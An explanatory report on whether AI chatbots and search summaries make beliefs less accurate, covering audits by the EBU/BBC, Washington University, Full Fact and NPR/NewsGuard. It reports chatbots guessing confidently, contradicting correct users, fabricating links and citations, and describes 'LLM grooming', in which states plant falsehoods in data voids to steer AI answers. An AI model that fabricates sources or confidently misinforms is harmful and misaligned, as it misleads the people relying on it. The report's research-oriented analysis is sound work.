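# Do AI chatbots make people's beliefs less accurate? The evidence, and a comparison with earlier changes in news sources

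## What it means for a source to make beliefs less accurate

A chatbot is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. People now ask chatbots questions that they used to answer with a search engine or the evening news, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together or what a party has promised on tax. Many people also use the technology without choosing to, because search engines place an AI summary, a machine-written answer, above their ordinary results. More than a billion people were using Google's version in March 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Both kinds of answer contain mistakes. Whether those mistakes leave the public believing more falsehoods than before is a separate and harder question, because it depends on how readers treat the answers and what they would have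 read instead.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word fragment, and it writes its answers one fragment at a time. It stores information about the world in billions of numerical weights. When a chatbot answers from these weights alone, the reader has no source page to check, and the answer is equally fluent whether or not the training text covered the point. Researchers call a chatbot's invented or unsupported statements hallucinations.

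Most current chatbots can also search the web. A search system fetches relevant pages, and the model writes its answer from them. Google, in its guide for website owners, calls this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model may first split the question into several searches. Retrieval provides more recent material and gives the reader links to check, but the pages may contain errors or the model may misread them. Google acknowledged in 2025 that its systems sometimes misinterpret web content and can struggle with "data voids", which are searches for which the web has little good material.

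An AI summary works much like a chatbot that searches, but with less conversation and a closer dependence on how search results are ranked. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reproduces Google's description of the process. The system checks that the ranked results fit the query, passes snippets from them to the model and may run related searches. The model writes the overview, and the system then links to pages that support it. Google argued in 2025 that this design helps AI Overviews mostly avoid the hallucinations of other language-model products, but its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that they "can and will make mistakes".

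A list of links differs from an AI summary because the search engine only ranks pages that other people wrote, and the reader picks one, sees who published it and works out the answer. Google still offers this view through a filter labelled "Web". But its AI summaries are becoming more like chatbots. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported in August that some AI Overviews now open fully expanded, with a box for follow-up questions that leads into AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported that by November the same Gemini 4 model was the default in AI Mode and handled the hardest AI Overview questions. Someone who searches Google may therefore be reading the output of the same model as someone who asks a chatbot.

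### Wrong answers, wrong beliefs, ignorance and overconfidence

Most published error rates come from audits, in which researchers ask a system set questions and grade the answers. One such analysis found that one in nine claims in AI Overviews was not supported by the source cited for it (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*). An unsupported claim can be true, so this figure is not a count of false statements. It also doesn't measure what readers came to believe, since they may skip a claim, forget it or already know it is wrong.

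Belief accuracy is how closely what a person believes matches the best available evidence. A person can fall short through ignorance (having no belief on the matter) or misperception (holding a false belief with some confidence). The difference matters because someone who knows they don't know the dose of a drug will probably look it up, while someone who is sure of the wrong dose has no reason to.

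People can also be overconfident, meaning more certain than their track record justifies. Someone who feels 95% sure of each of a hundred answers but gets 75 right is overconfident, even though most of the answers are correct.

A source can make someone's beliefs more accurate overall while also increasing the number of false beliefs they hold. Suppose a chatbot answers a hundred questions for someone who knew none of the answers, gets ninety right and ten wrong, and the person believes all of it. That person has learned ninety correct answers and picked up ten misperceptions. It would be correct to say that the chatbot informed them, and also that it spread false beliefs. Much of the disagreement over chatbots and truth seems to come from people counting different things.

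### How surveys score beliefs

The simplest score is the share of questions a person answers correctly. Many studies use an agreement scale instead. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of trials led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with equal numbers of true and false statements, before and after researching a topic.

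The test needs true statements as well as false ones because general distrust can look like good judgement when all the items are false, as Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. Suppose a person rates true claims at 5 and false claims at 3 on average, then becomes cynical about everything and rates them at 4 and 2 (invented figures). Scored on the false claims alone, this person has improved. Guay and colleagues recommend measuring discernment, which is the mean belief rating for true items minus the mean for false items. This person's discernment is 2 both times, so they have not become better at telling true claims from false ones.

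They also advise looking at belief in true claims and belief in false claims separately, because the same change in the gap between them can arise in different ways. In the experiment reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, at 5.08 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. Belief in false claims averaged 2.80 among people who had received a full briefing and 3.03 among people who had received none. The whole gain in discernment came from lower belief in false claims, which is the pattern one would hope for.

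All of these scores depend on the answer key. Luettgau and colleagues used a key that marks as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates. Some scientists have claimed that, whether or not they are right, so a participant who knew about the dispute lost points for answering correctly. A few such items should mostly add noise when researchers compare two sources with the same questions, but they matter more when someone uses the scores to measure how well informed the public is.

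A survey can distinguish a misperception from a bad guess only if it also asks how confident people are. *Beyond innumeracy* (Lutz and Bitschnau, 2025) reports a survey in which 3,204 people in Switzerland answered eight questions about immigration and rated their confidence in their answers. Each person's misperception score is the distance between their estimate and the official figure, multiplied by their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the eight questions. The guessing score is calculated the same way, but with one minus the confidence. For instance, the official unemployment rate among foreigners was 4%, so someone who estimated 24% with confidence 0.5 would be off by 20 points, with 10 counted as misperception and 10 as guessing. Across the sample, guessing was about twice as large as misperception, so most of the inaccuracy that a conventional survey would have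 reported as false belief was guessing.

Even when people say they are certain of a false claim, they may not believe it firmly. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, put the same questions to the same people twice. People who were 100% certain of an answer the first time gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time if it was correct, but only about 0.75 if it was wrong. Graham describes many of these wrong answers as "miseducated" guesses, which people infer on the spot from related things they have heard. For example, a respondent who thinks the media make up stories about Donald Trump may conclude that a true report about him is false. Graham's result suggests that even the low Swiss misperception scores could be too high. It also means that a confident wrong answer given minutes after a chatbot session is weak evidence of a lasting false belief, so follow-up surveys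 are worth doing.

### The comparison source and random assignment

Whether a source makes a person's beliefs more or less accurate depends on what they would have used instead. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a pharmacist or a stranger's forum post, and quite often it is nothing, because the question was not worth ten minutes of searching.

Whether a source makes beliefs less accurate can depend on the comparison group. *Althea* (2026) tested an AI fact-checking assistant. At a follow-up, people who had used either of two versions of the assistant judged about 58% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had received no help and 77% for people who had searched for themselves. The assistant therefore raised accuracy by about nine percentage points relative to no help, but lowered it by about nineteen relative to searching. Right after the session, the assistant's users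 were clearly more confident than the unaided group. By the follow-up that difference had disappeared, although they were still more accurate.

The source that chatbots are compared with also changes over time. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with a search engine without AI features, which most people no longer get when they search.

A survey comparing what chatbot users and non-users know cannot show whether chatbots caused the difference. If users are better informed, chatbots may have taught them, but educated people may also have taken up chatbots earlier, or people who follow an election closely may have more questions to ask. If users are worse informed, they may have turned to chatbots because they were already confused. Statisticians can adjust for education or political interest if the survey measured them, but can do little about traits it did not measure. Asking users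 whether the replies were accurate does little to help, because someone misled by a fluent error would also say yes. In a UK survey after the 2024 election, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information and gave a view thought the replies were accurate.

Random assignment avoids this problem. When chance decides who uses a chatbot and who uses a search engine, the two groups are alike on average in schooling, interest and other traits, including those nobody measured. If their beliefs then differ by more than chance would produce, the source is the likely cause. Dropout can undo this balance. In *Althea*, only 45.8% of the people who searched for themselves returned for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. If the less able or less diligent searchers were more likely to drop out, the 77% is too high. Experiments also tend to cover one sitting and questions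 chosen by the researchers, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a whole population changes its habits for years.

### A formula for the path from answer to belief

The chance that a reader ends up with a right belief after consulting a source can be calculated from four probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the source gives a right answer, *a* the chance that the reader accepts a right answer, and *w* the chance that the reader accepts a wrong one. Let *b* be the chance that a reader who rejects the answer ends up right by relying on prior knowledge, another source or a guess.

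A reader can then arrive at the truth by accepting a right answer, which happens with probability *qa*. Otherwise the reader must reject the answer, whether it was right, with probability *q*(1 − *a*), or wrong, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*), and then get there unaided. Adding these up gives

P(correct) = qa + b[q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − w)]

The values in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves. They represent a case in which people trust a chatbot more than a search result, whether it is right or wrong.

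| | q | a | w | b | Right by accepting | Right after rejecting | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.855 | 0.024 | about 0.88 |
| Search engine | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 0.76 |

With the chatbot's other values fixed, its line simplifies to 0.06 + 0.91*q*, which is above the search engine's 0.76 when *q* is above about 0.77. So this chatbot could be slightly less accurate than the search engine, at 0.78 against 0.80, and still leave its readers better informed, even though they believe 85% of its mistakes.

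The reason is that trust helps when a source is mostly right. A reader gains 1 − *b*, here 0.6, by accepting a right answer they would have rejected, and loses *b*, here 0.4, by accepting a wrong one, and the first case is more common. Guay and colleagues similarly argue that because true news stories far outnumber false ones, an intervention that makes people suspicious of all news can do more harm than good.

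The same chatbot can make a reader who already knows the subject less accurate. If a specialist has a 0.95 chance of being right unaided and trusts the chatbot to the same degree, their accuracy falls to about 0.91. In general, if *b* is also the chance of being right without asking, a source helps only when *qa*(1 − *b*) is larger than (1 − *q*)*wb*.

Audits estimate *q*, at least for the questions the auditors chose. To estimate *a* and *w*, researchers need an experiment in which they control which answers are wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), each participant answered six multiple-choice questions while seeing a chatbot's answer to each, and three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. This design lets researchers measure warranted and unwarranted trust separately. But it also fixes *q* at one half, so the participants' overall scores can't be used to predict how well people would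 do with a chatbot that is right far more often.

For simplicity, the formula treats *b* as the same in all cases. On a yes-or-no question *b* varies, because a reader who rejects the source's answer is correct only if that answer was wrong. Allowing for this barely changes the invented example, with the chatbot dropping to 0.87 and the search engine staying at 0.76. A difference in *b* between the sources would matter more. Someone who distrusts the first search result has others just below it, but a chatbot's reply may be the only answer on the screen. If *b* were 0.7 for the search engine and still 0.4 for the chatbot, the search engine would reach 0.82 and the chatbot would need a *q* of about 0.84 to match it. P(correct) also counts both a blank and a confident error as not correct, so researchers who care about misperceptions have to record confidence separately.

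## How often chatbots get facts and news wrong

Published failure rates for AI answers range from under 3% to more than half, partly because auditors count different things. Some grade single claims and others grade whole answers. A claim may fail one audit because it is false and another because the page cited for it doesn't mention it. Only some of these rates are very useful for estimating *q*, the chance that a source gives a right answer.

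### Where an answer can fail

A chatbot can make errors when it recalls information from memory, searches, summarizes the results, or links to supporting sources. Journalists recorded examples of each kind of error for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news.

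Some hallucinations start with a fact the model hasn't learned. The capital of France appears in the training text thousands of times, but a minor official's birthday may appear only once, and the model can't work it out from a general pattern. If someone asks for the birthday, the model can still produce a plausible date, because a date usually follows such a question.

Further training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests give developers little reason to do this. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, whom the EBU quotes, argue that training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". In an invented example, a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that knows 60 of 100 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 60. If it guesses the other 40 and gets four right, it scores 64 but also gives 36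 wrong answers. The guessing model ranks higher, although it would give users false beliefs on questions where the cautious model would leave them uninformed. If each wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right.

The assistants in the broadcasters' test refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. Some of their wrong answers contradicted users who were correct. When a journalist asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been and suggested that the journalist might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

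A model's memory also goes out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Searching the web should prevent such mistakes, but it can return old material. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

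Some sources were poor regardless of their date. ChatGPT and Copilot both drew on a site that the Czech army's secret service had designated as spreading Russian disinformation to explain why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports.

Even when the search finds a good source, the summary can distort it. ChatGPT wrote that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer therefore implied a share of 11% instead of 86%. Perplexity also changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a quotation from a union leader, and kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant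 problem with the quotation's accuracy.

Chatbots can give bad links for true claims as well as false ones. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini produced plausible-looking links to pages that did not exist. The Swiss broadcaster SRF checked the two sources for a ChatGPT answer about China's exports and found that neither contained many of the figures. The figures may have been correct, but a reader could not confirm them from the links.

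The assistants also presented opinion and satire as fact. A Czech politician said in an interview that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, and Copilot repeated the claim without attributing it. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a comedy segment without saying it was comedy.

### The EBU and BBC study of October 2025

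The 22 broadcasters worked in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each asked the free version of each assistant the same 30 questions. The questions came from audience searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Some broadcasters added questions about local news, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The main percentages are based on the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions.

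In all, 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy (including that of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the answer added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. On each point they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some" meant minor errors that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant" meant errors that could.

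The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The table compares the assistants. Its factual accuracy column, calculated from the EBU's published counts, leaves out quotations, so its overall figure is 17% rather than 20%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
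|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. It did not also do best on quotations, as 20% of its answers that used them had significant problems with them. Across all four assistants, the journalists rated 50% of answers completely accurate and another 31% as having only minor inaccuracies. These figures matter more than the 45% for judging what readers come to believe.

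Accuracy also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?". The assistants did worst on numbers that were changing, complicated sequences of events and disputed judgements. Graders also have no simple answer key for a question such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", where 40% of answers had a significant issue.

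### What the 45% measures

The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the study, overstated the result by giving 45% as the share of the time that assistants misrepresent news. Only 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, and the other 25 percentage points came from answers that failed only on other criteria. A correct answer with no direct link to a source counted as having a significant sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link. About 34% of the other three assistants' answers had at least one significant problem.

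The wording of the prompts probably added to the sourcing problems. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants handled their journalism. Gemini credited a broadcaster or another outlet without a supporting link in 54% of its answers, for example by writing "according to CBC News" above five links to other organisations. None of the other assistants did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. Few ordinary users start a question this way, so Gemini's 72% is a poor estimate of how often they would have encountered these sourcing problems.

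Other choices could have made the assistants look better than they were in daily use. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from reading their sites, but they lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters also had to settle the questions well in advance, which left out most fast-developing stories, and they did not pick questions designed to make the assistants fail.

The graders had a stake in the result because public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences. When the EBU published the study, its members were also pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four, but the journalists still knew that every answer came from a machine. Mixing in answers written by people would have tested for bias against chatbots. Project teams did check whether evidence supported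 each significant issue, and many of the published examples are plain errors that anyone can verify. Bias is more likely to have affected judgements about missing context or tone.

Newsrooms also seem to have judged answers by different standards. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%. In *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), Germany's international broadcaster DW reported 53% and 29% for the answers it reviewed. The BBC's figures were 37% and 25%. Both worked in English, so language cannot explain that gap. Differences in strictness probably explain part of it, but the BBC's figures also include its local questions, and the assistants may have handled the two broadcasters' websites differently.

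The study's biggest limitation for judging the effect on beliefs is that nobody graded a comparison source, such as the first page of search results or a set of news articles, in the same way. Many newspaper articles would fail the sourcing test because they do not link to the documents and interviews behind them. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations sometimes make the kinds of errors it studied, but argues that they have procedures for correcting them and assistants do not. That is a reasonable argument about accountability, but it doesn't show which source is wrong more often. Chatbots have not always done worse in tests that included a comparison. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that chatbots repeated foreign propaganda uncritically less often than search engines did, although AI summaries did worse.

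### Changes since the BBC's first round

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. DW reported that almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors. In the second round, the BBC graded 237 answers, including some to local questions, and the share with significant issues fell to 37%.

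Most of the improvement was in areas other than factual accuracy. Significant problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and with context from 22% to 13%. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. Gemini's accuracy problems dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate how much the products improved.

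The 45% describes products available in mid-2025, when ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the time the study came out in October 2025, ChatGPT had already moved to a version of GPT-5. The EBU said then that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

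### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support. The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and captured the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview, and to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. They sorted the results into five groups.

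| Verdict | Share of claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., which the sources only imply |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, where one source gives 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, where the source describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
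| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS, a seller that no cited page names |

The last three groups make up the 11%. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each group, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had rated the overview too favorably.

Some of the claims that no cited page mentioned may well be true, such as the one about AXS selling Coachella tickets. The researchers also could not reliably collect material from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and similar sites, so a true claim backed only by a YouTube video would have counted as not mentioned. YouTube alone accounted for 5.5% of citations, the largest share of any site. A false claim, on the other hand, counts as supported if it repeats an error on a cited page.

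The share of claims that a cited page contradicts, 2.7%, is probably a closer measure of how many claims are false. It would equal the true share of false claims only if the cited pages were always right and every claim they did not mention were true. The true share could be higher or lower, and there is no way to tell which from the audit.

These rates look much lower than the EBU's because they are measured per claim rather than per answer. If each of an overview's 13 claims had an independent 2.7% chance of being contradicted, about 30% of overviews would contain at least one contradicted claim. With an 11% chance of being unsupported, about 78% would contain at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster in particular overviews, so the true shares are likely to be lower, but a small error rate per claim can still produce a large one per answer. The rate per claim matters more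 to a reader looking for one fact, and the rate per answer matters more to someone who takes in the whole text.

Xu and colleagues compared the overviews' sources with ordinary search results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, while those on the first page of results for the same searches averaged 0.61. Only 60% of the citations and 49% of the search results had a score, and an earlier study by Aral and colleagues had found the reverse. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI Overviews simply replace good sources with bad ones. However, the credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to how faithfully the overviews reported them. A reader who used the ordinary results would have seen somewhat less credible sites on average, but would have avoided the errors that the summary added.

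More than half of the overviews in this sample were about sport or entertainment, and only 74 were about health. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a far worse result from an audit of 3,474 overviews on medical questions. Of the 12,175 statements that the auditors could score against their citations, an automated checker judged 52.9% unsupported. Of all the statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual but had no citation.

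Different methods may explain some of the difference between 11% and 53%, so Google's medical summaries aren't necessarily five times less faithful. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited, while the medical auditors took only statements with direct citations and checked each against the text cited for it. A statement supported only by a page cited elsewhere in the overview could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. The two teams also used different automated checkers, which may have different thresholds for support. The medical figure is good reason to doubt that a link beside a health claim confirms it, but it doesn't measure how often the claims are wrong.

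### Rating political claims

People also ask chatbots to check claims they have seen elsewhere. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

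The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, they combined the share of a model's uses of the label that were correct (precision) with the share of the claims deserving that label that it found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six labels, and perfect agreement scores 1. Models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Picking labels at random would score about 0.17 if all six labels were equally common, so the weakest models did no better than chance.

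The 70% to 90% error rate counts near misses as full errors, so it does not measure how often the models were wrong about the facts. A model that rated a "Pants on Fire" claim "False" was penalised as much as one that rated it "True", although "False" would have left a reader with roughly the right belief. Professional fact-checkers might also disagree over neighbouring labels. The test is better evidence that the models could not reproduce PolitiFact's fine distinctions than that they would mislead people about which claims are true.

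The models improved most when the researchers gave them relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which raised the best setup's score from 0.27 to 0.90. Versions with extra step-by-step reasoning scored only 0.06 points higher on average. Web search brought moderate gains for OpenAI's models, which often found PolitiFact or other credible sources, but Google's models rarely retrieved useful citations.

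DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. The size of the gain should be treated with caution, because the summaries came from the same articles that explained the ratings, so the models were given something close to the answers. No such article is available for a claim made this morning. Still, the result fits the broadcasters' examples, in which old or unsuitable sources led to wrong answers. It also suggests that chatbots will be most reliable on claims that people have already checked.

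### Evidence on newer chatbots

Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, has begun testing the leading chatbots regularly. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked several models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The models answered many questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive subjects.

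The remaining mistakes resemble those of 2025. Some models gave old figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. Some answers also changed between days, so a chatbot may get a question about an entitlement wrong one day and right the next. A single round of questions, like the EBU's, cannot detect this.

Chatbots still struggle with new falsehoods. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases even after the charity had published a correction. Answers with accurate facts may also mislead. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots had the facts right but handled context badly enough to lend some legitimacy to conspiracy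 theories.

Full Fact asked too few questions, and they differed too much from the broadcasters', to replace the 45% with a current number. Of the older rates, Gemini's 76% is probably the least useful now, because it depended mostly on how one model handled links under an unusual instruction, and Google has since moved to Gemini 4 in its search products. The Washington University figure is more recent, but it too predates Google's use of Gemini 4 for the hardest AI Overview questions. The 17% to 20% rate of significant accuracy problems is probably too high for simple, settled questions put to a current chatbot. There is less reason to think so for questions about a changing death toll or a rule that varies by place, since newer models still make mistakes of that kind.

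## How chatbots and search engines handle planted falsehoods

Most of the errors described so far were accidents, such as an outdated page or a misread statistic. Governments and their supporters also publish false stories on purpose, and some now write for AI systems as well as for people. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network of sites called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, the network aims more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade readers directly.

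### How a planted story reaches an answer

A planted story can get into a chatbot's answer through the model's training text or through a web search. Planting a story through search works best in a data void, a topic with little reliable coverage. Suppose a website invents a story that a junior minister in a small country bought a villa with aid money, and fifty other sites copy it. No newspaper has investigated, because few editors would assign a reporter to a purchase that never happened. When someone asks a chatbot about the villa, the search finds only pages that repeat the story. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes the concern that hostile states are targeting such gaps, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that a single planted page can be enough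 to sway an answer, and that a written summary can hide credibility cues that a list of links would show.

A search engine would find the same fifty pages. A reader scanning the links might notice that all the sites are unfamiliar, while a chatbot might point this out or summarize the pages in one confident paragraph. A chatbot's citation of a propaganda site doesn't prove that anyone targeted chatbots, since the site may have been the only one to cover the subject.

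On most subjects, chatbots find better material. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chat assistants mostly cited highly credible sources and relied heavily on fact-checking sites. The assistants cited roughly 28,700 sources, including about 130 disinformation sources on Russia and Ukraine. Roughly three-quarters of these disinformation sources had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

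The wording of the question matters too. "Did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" can be answered yes or no, but "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumes that it did. A search based on the second question is likely to favour pages based on the same assumption. Any direct answer will be false, so the chatbot has to tell the user that the assumption is wrong. Leading questions are also a more important test of the effect on beliefs, because the people who ask them may already believe the falsehood. A good answer could correct that belief, while a bad one would add details that make it more convincing.

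### The NPR and NewsGuard test of July 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports an experiment that compared how chatbots and search engines handled planted falsehoods, a comparison missing from the broadcasters' study. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. All had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The researchers wrote one neutral question and one leading question about each narrative.

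In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR also collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, along with any AI summaries from the first three. Yandex rarely produced summaries.

One of the stories concerned a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia shelled in June. Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise. Gemini added that the claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign". The monastery is a UNESCO World Heritage Site and its shelling was major news, so the chatbots probably had plenty of reliable reports to draw on, unlike in the villa example.

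Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries most often failed completely to challenge a narrative, followed by the search results and then the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of those they addressed, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

NPR found that the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates to the search engines, so the chatbots' advantage over search doesn't seem to come from avoiding propaganda sites. The chatbots may have done better because they sometimes assessed the sources they found. When asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A search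 engine can show the same state media article, but the reader has to work out what is wrong with it. Bad sources can still do harm, though. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones.

### How NPR scored the answers

NPR checked whether each AI answer did three things: open with an accurate yes or no or a challenge to the misleading premise, analyse the claim or its sources accurately in the body, and reach the right conclusion. It rated an answer that did all three a debunk, one that did none a complete failure, and any other "muddled".

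A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with nine false articles about the monastery and one accurate report would therefore have passed, even if the accurate report was the last link. That report might not have needed to address the false claim, because NPR counted links that gave broader context as relevant. A reader who opened only the first two or three links could have come away believing the falsehood. The chatbots' lower failure rate is more impressive given how easily a page of search results could pass.

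However, the comparison also favoured the chatbots, because NPR counted only their complete failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a claim about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story; pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI noted that it could not find official confirmation. NPR counted such answers as neither debunks nor complete failures. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, doubted that a caveat after several repetitions of the falsehood was much of a defence.

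Including Yandex may also have made search look worse. Yandex is Russian and could well return more Russian state media than Google does, so the average for the four engines may be a poor estimate of what a Google user would have seen.

The test was small and only in English. Each chatbot answered 30 questions, two about each of 15 stories, so one answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. Google's summaries appeared for 27 questions and Bing's for fewer than half, so Bing's poor result is especially uncertain. NPR judged the central claims and did not check every sentence, so an answer could count as a debunk and still contain other errors.

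Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that queries like these are "rare" and do not represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. They are right that the questions were unusual. NewsGuard chose stories that it already knew to be false and in circulation, and half of the questions assumed the stories were true. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often an ordinary question gets a false answer. This matters less when comparing chatbots with search engines, since both were given the same questions.

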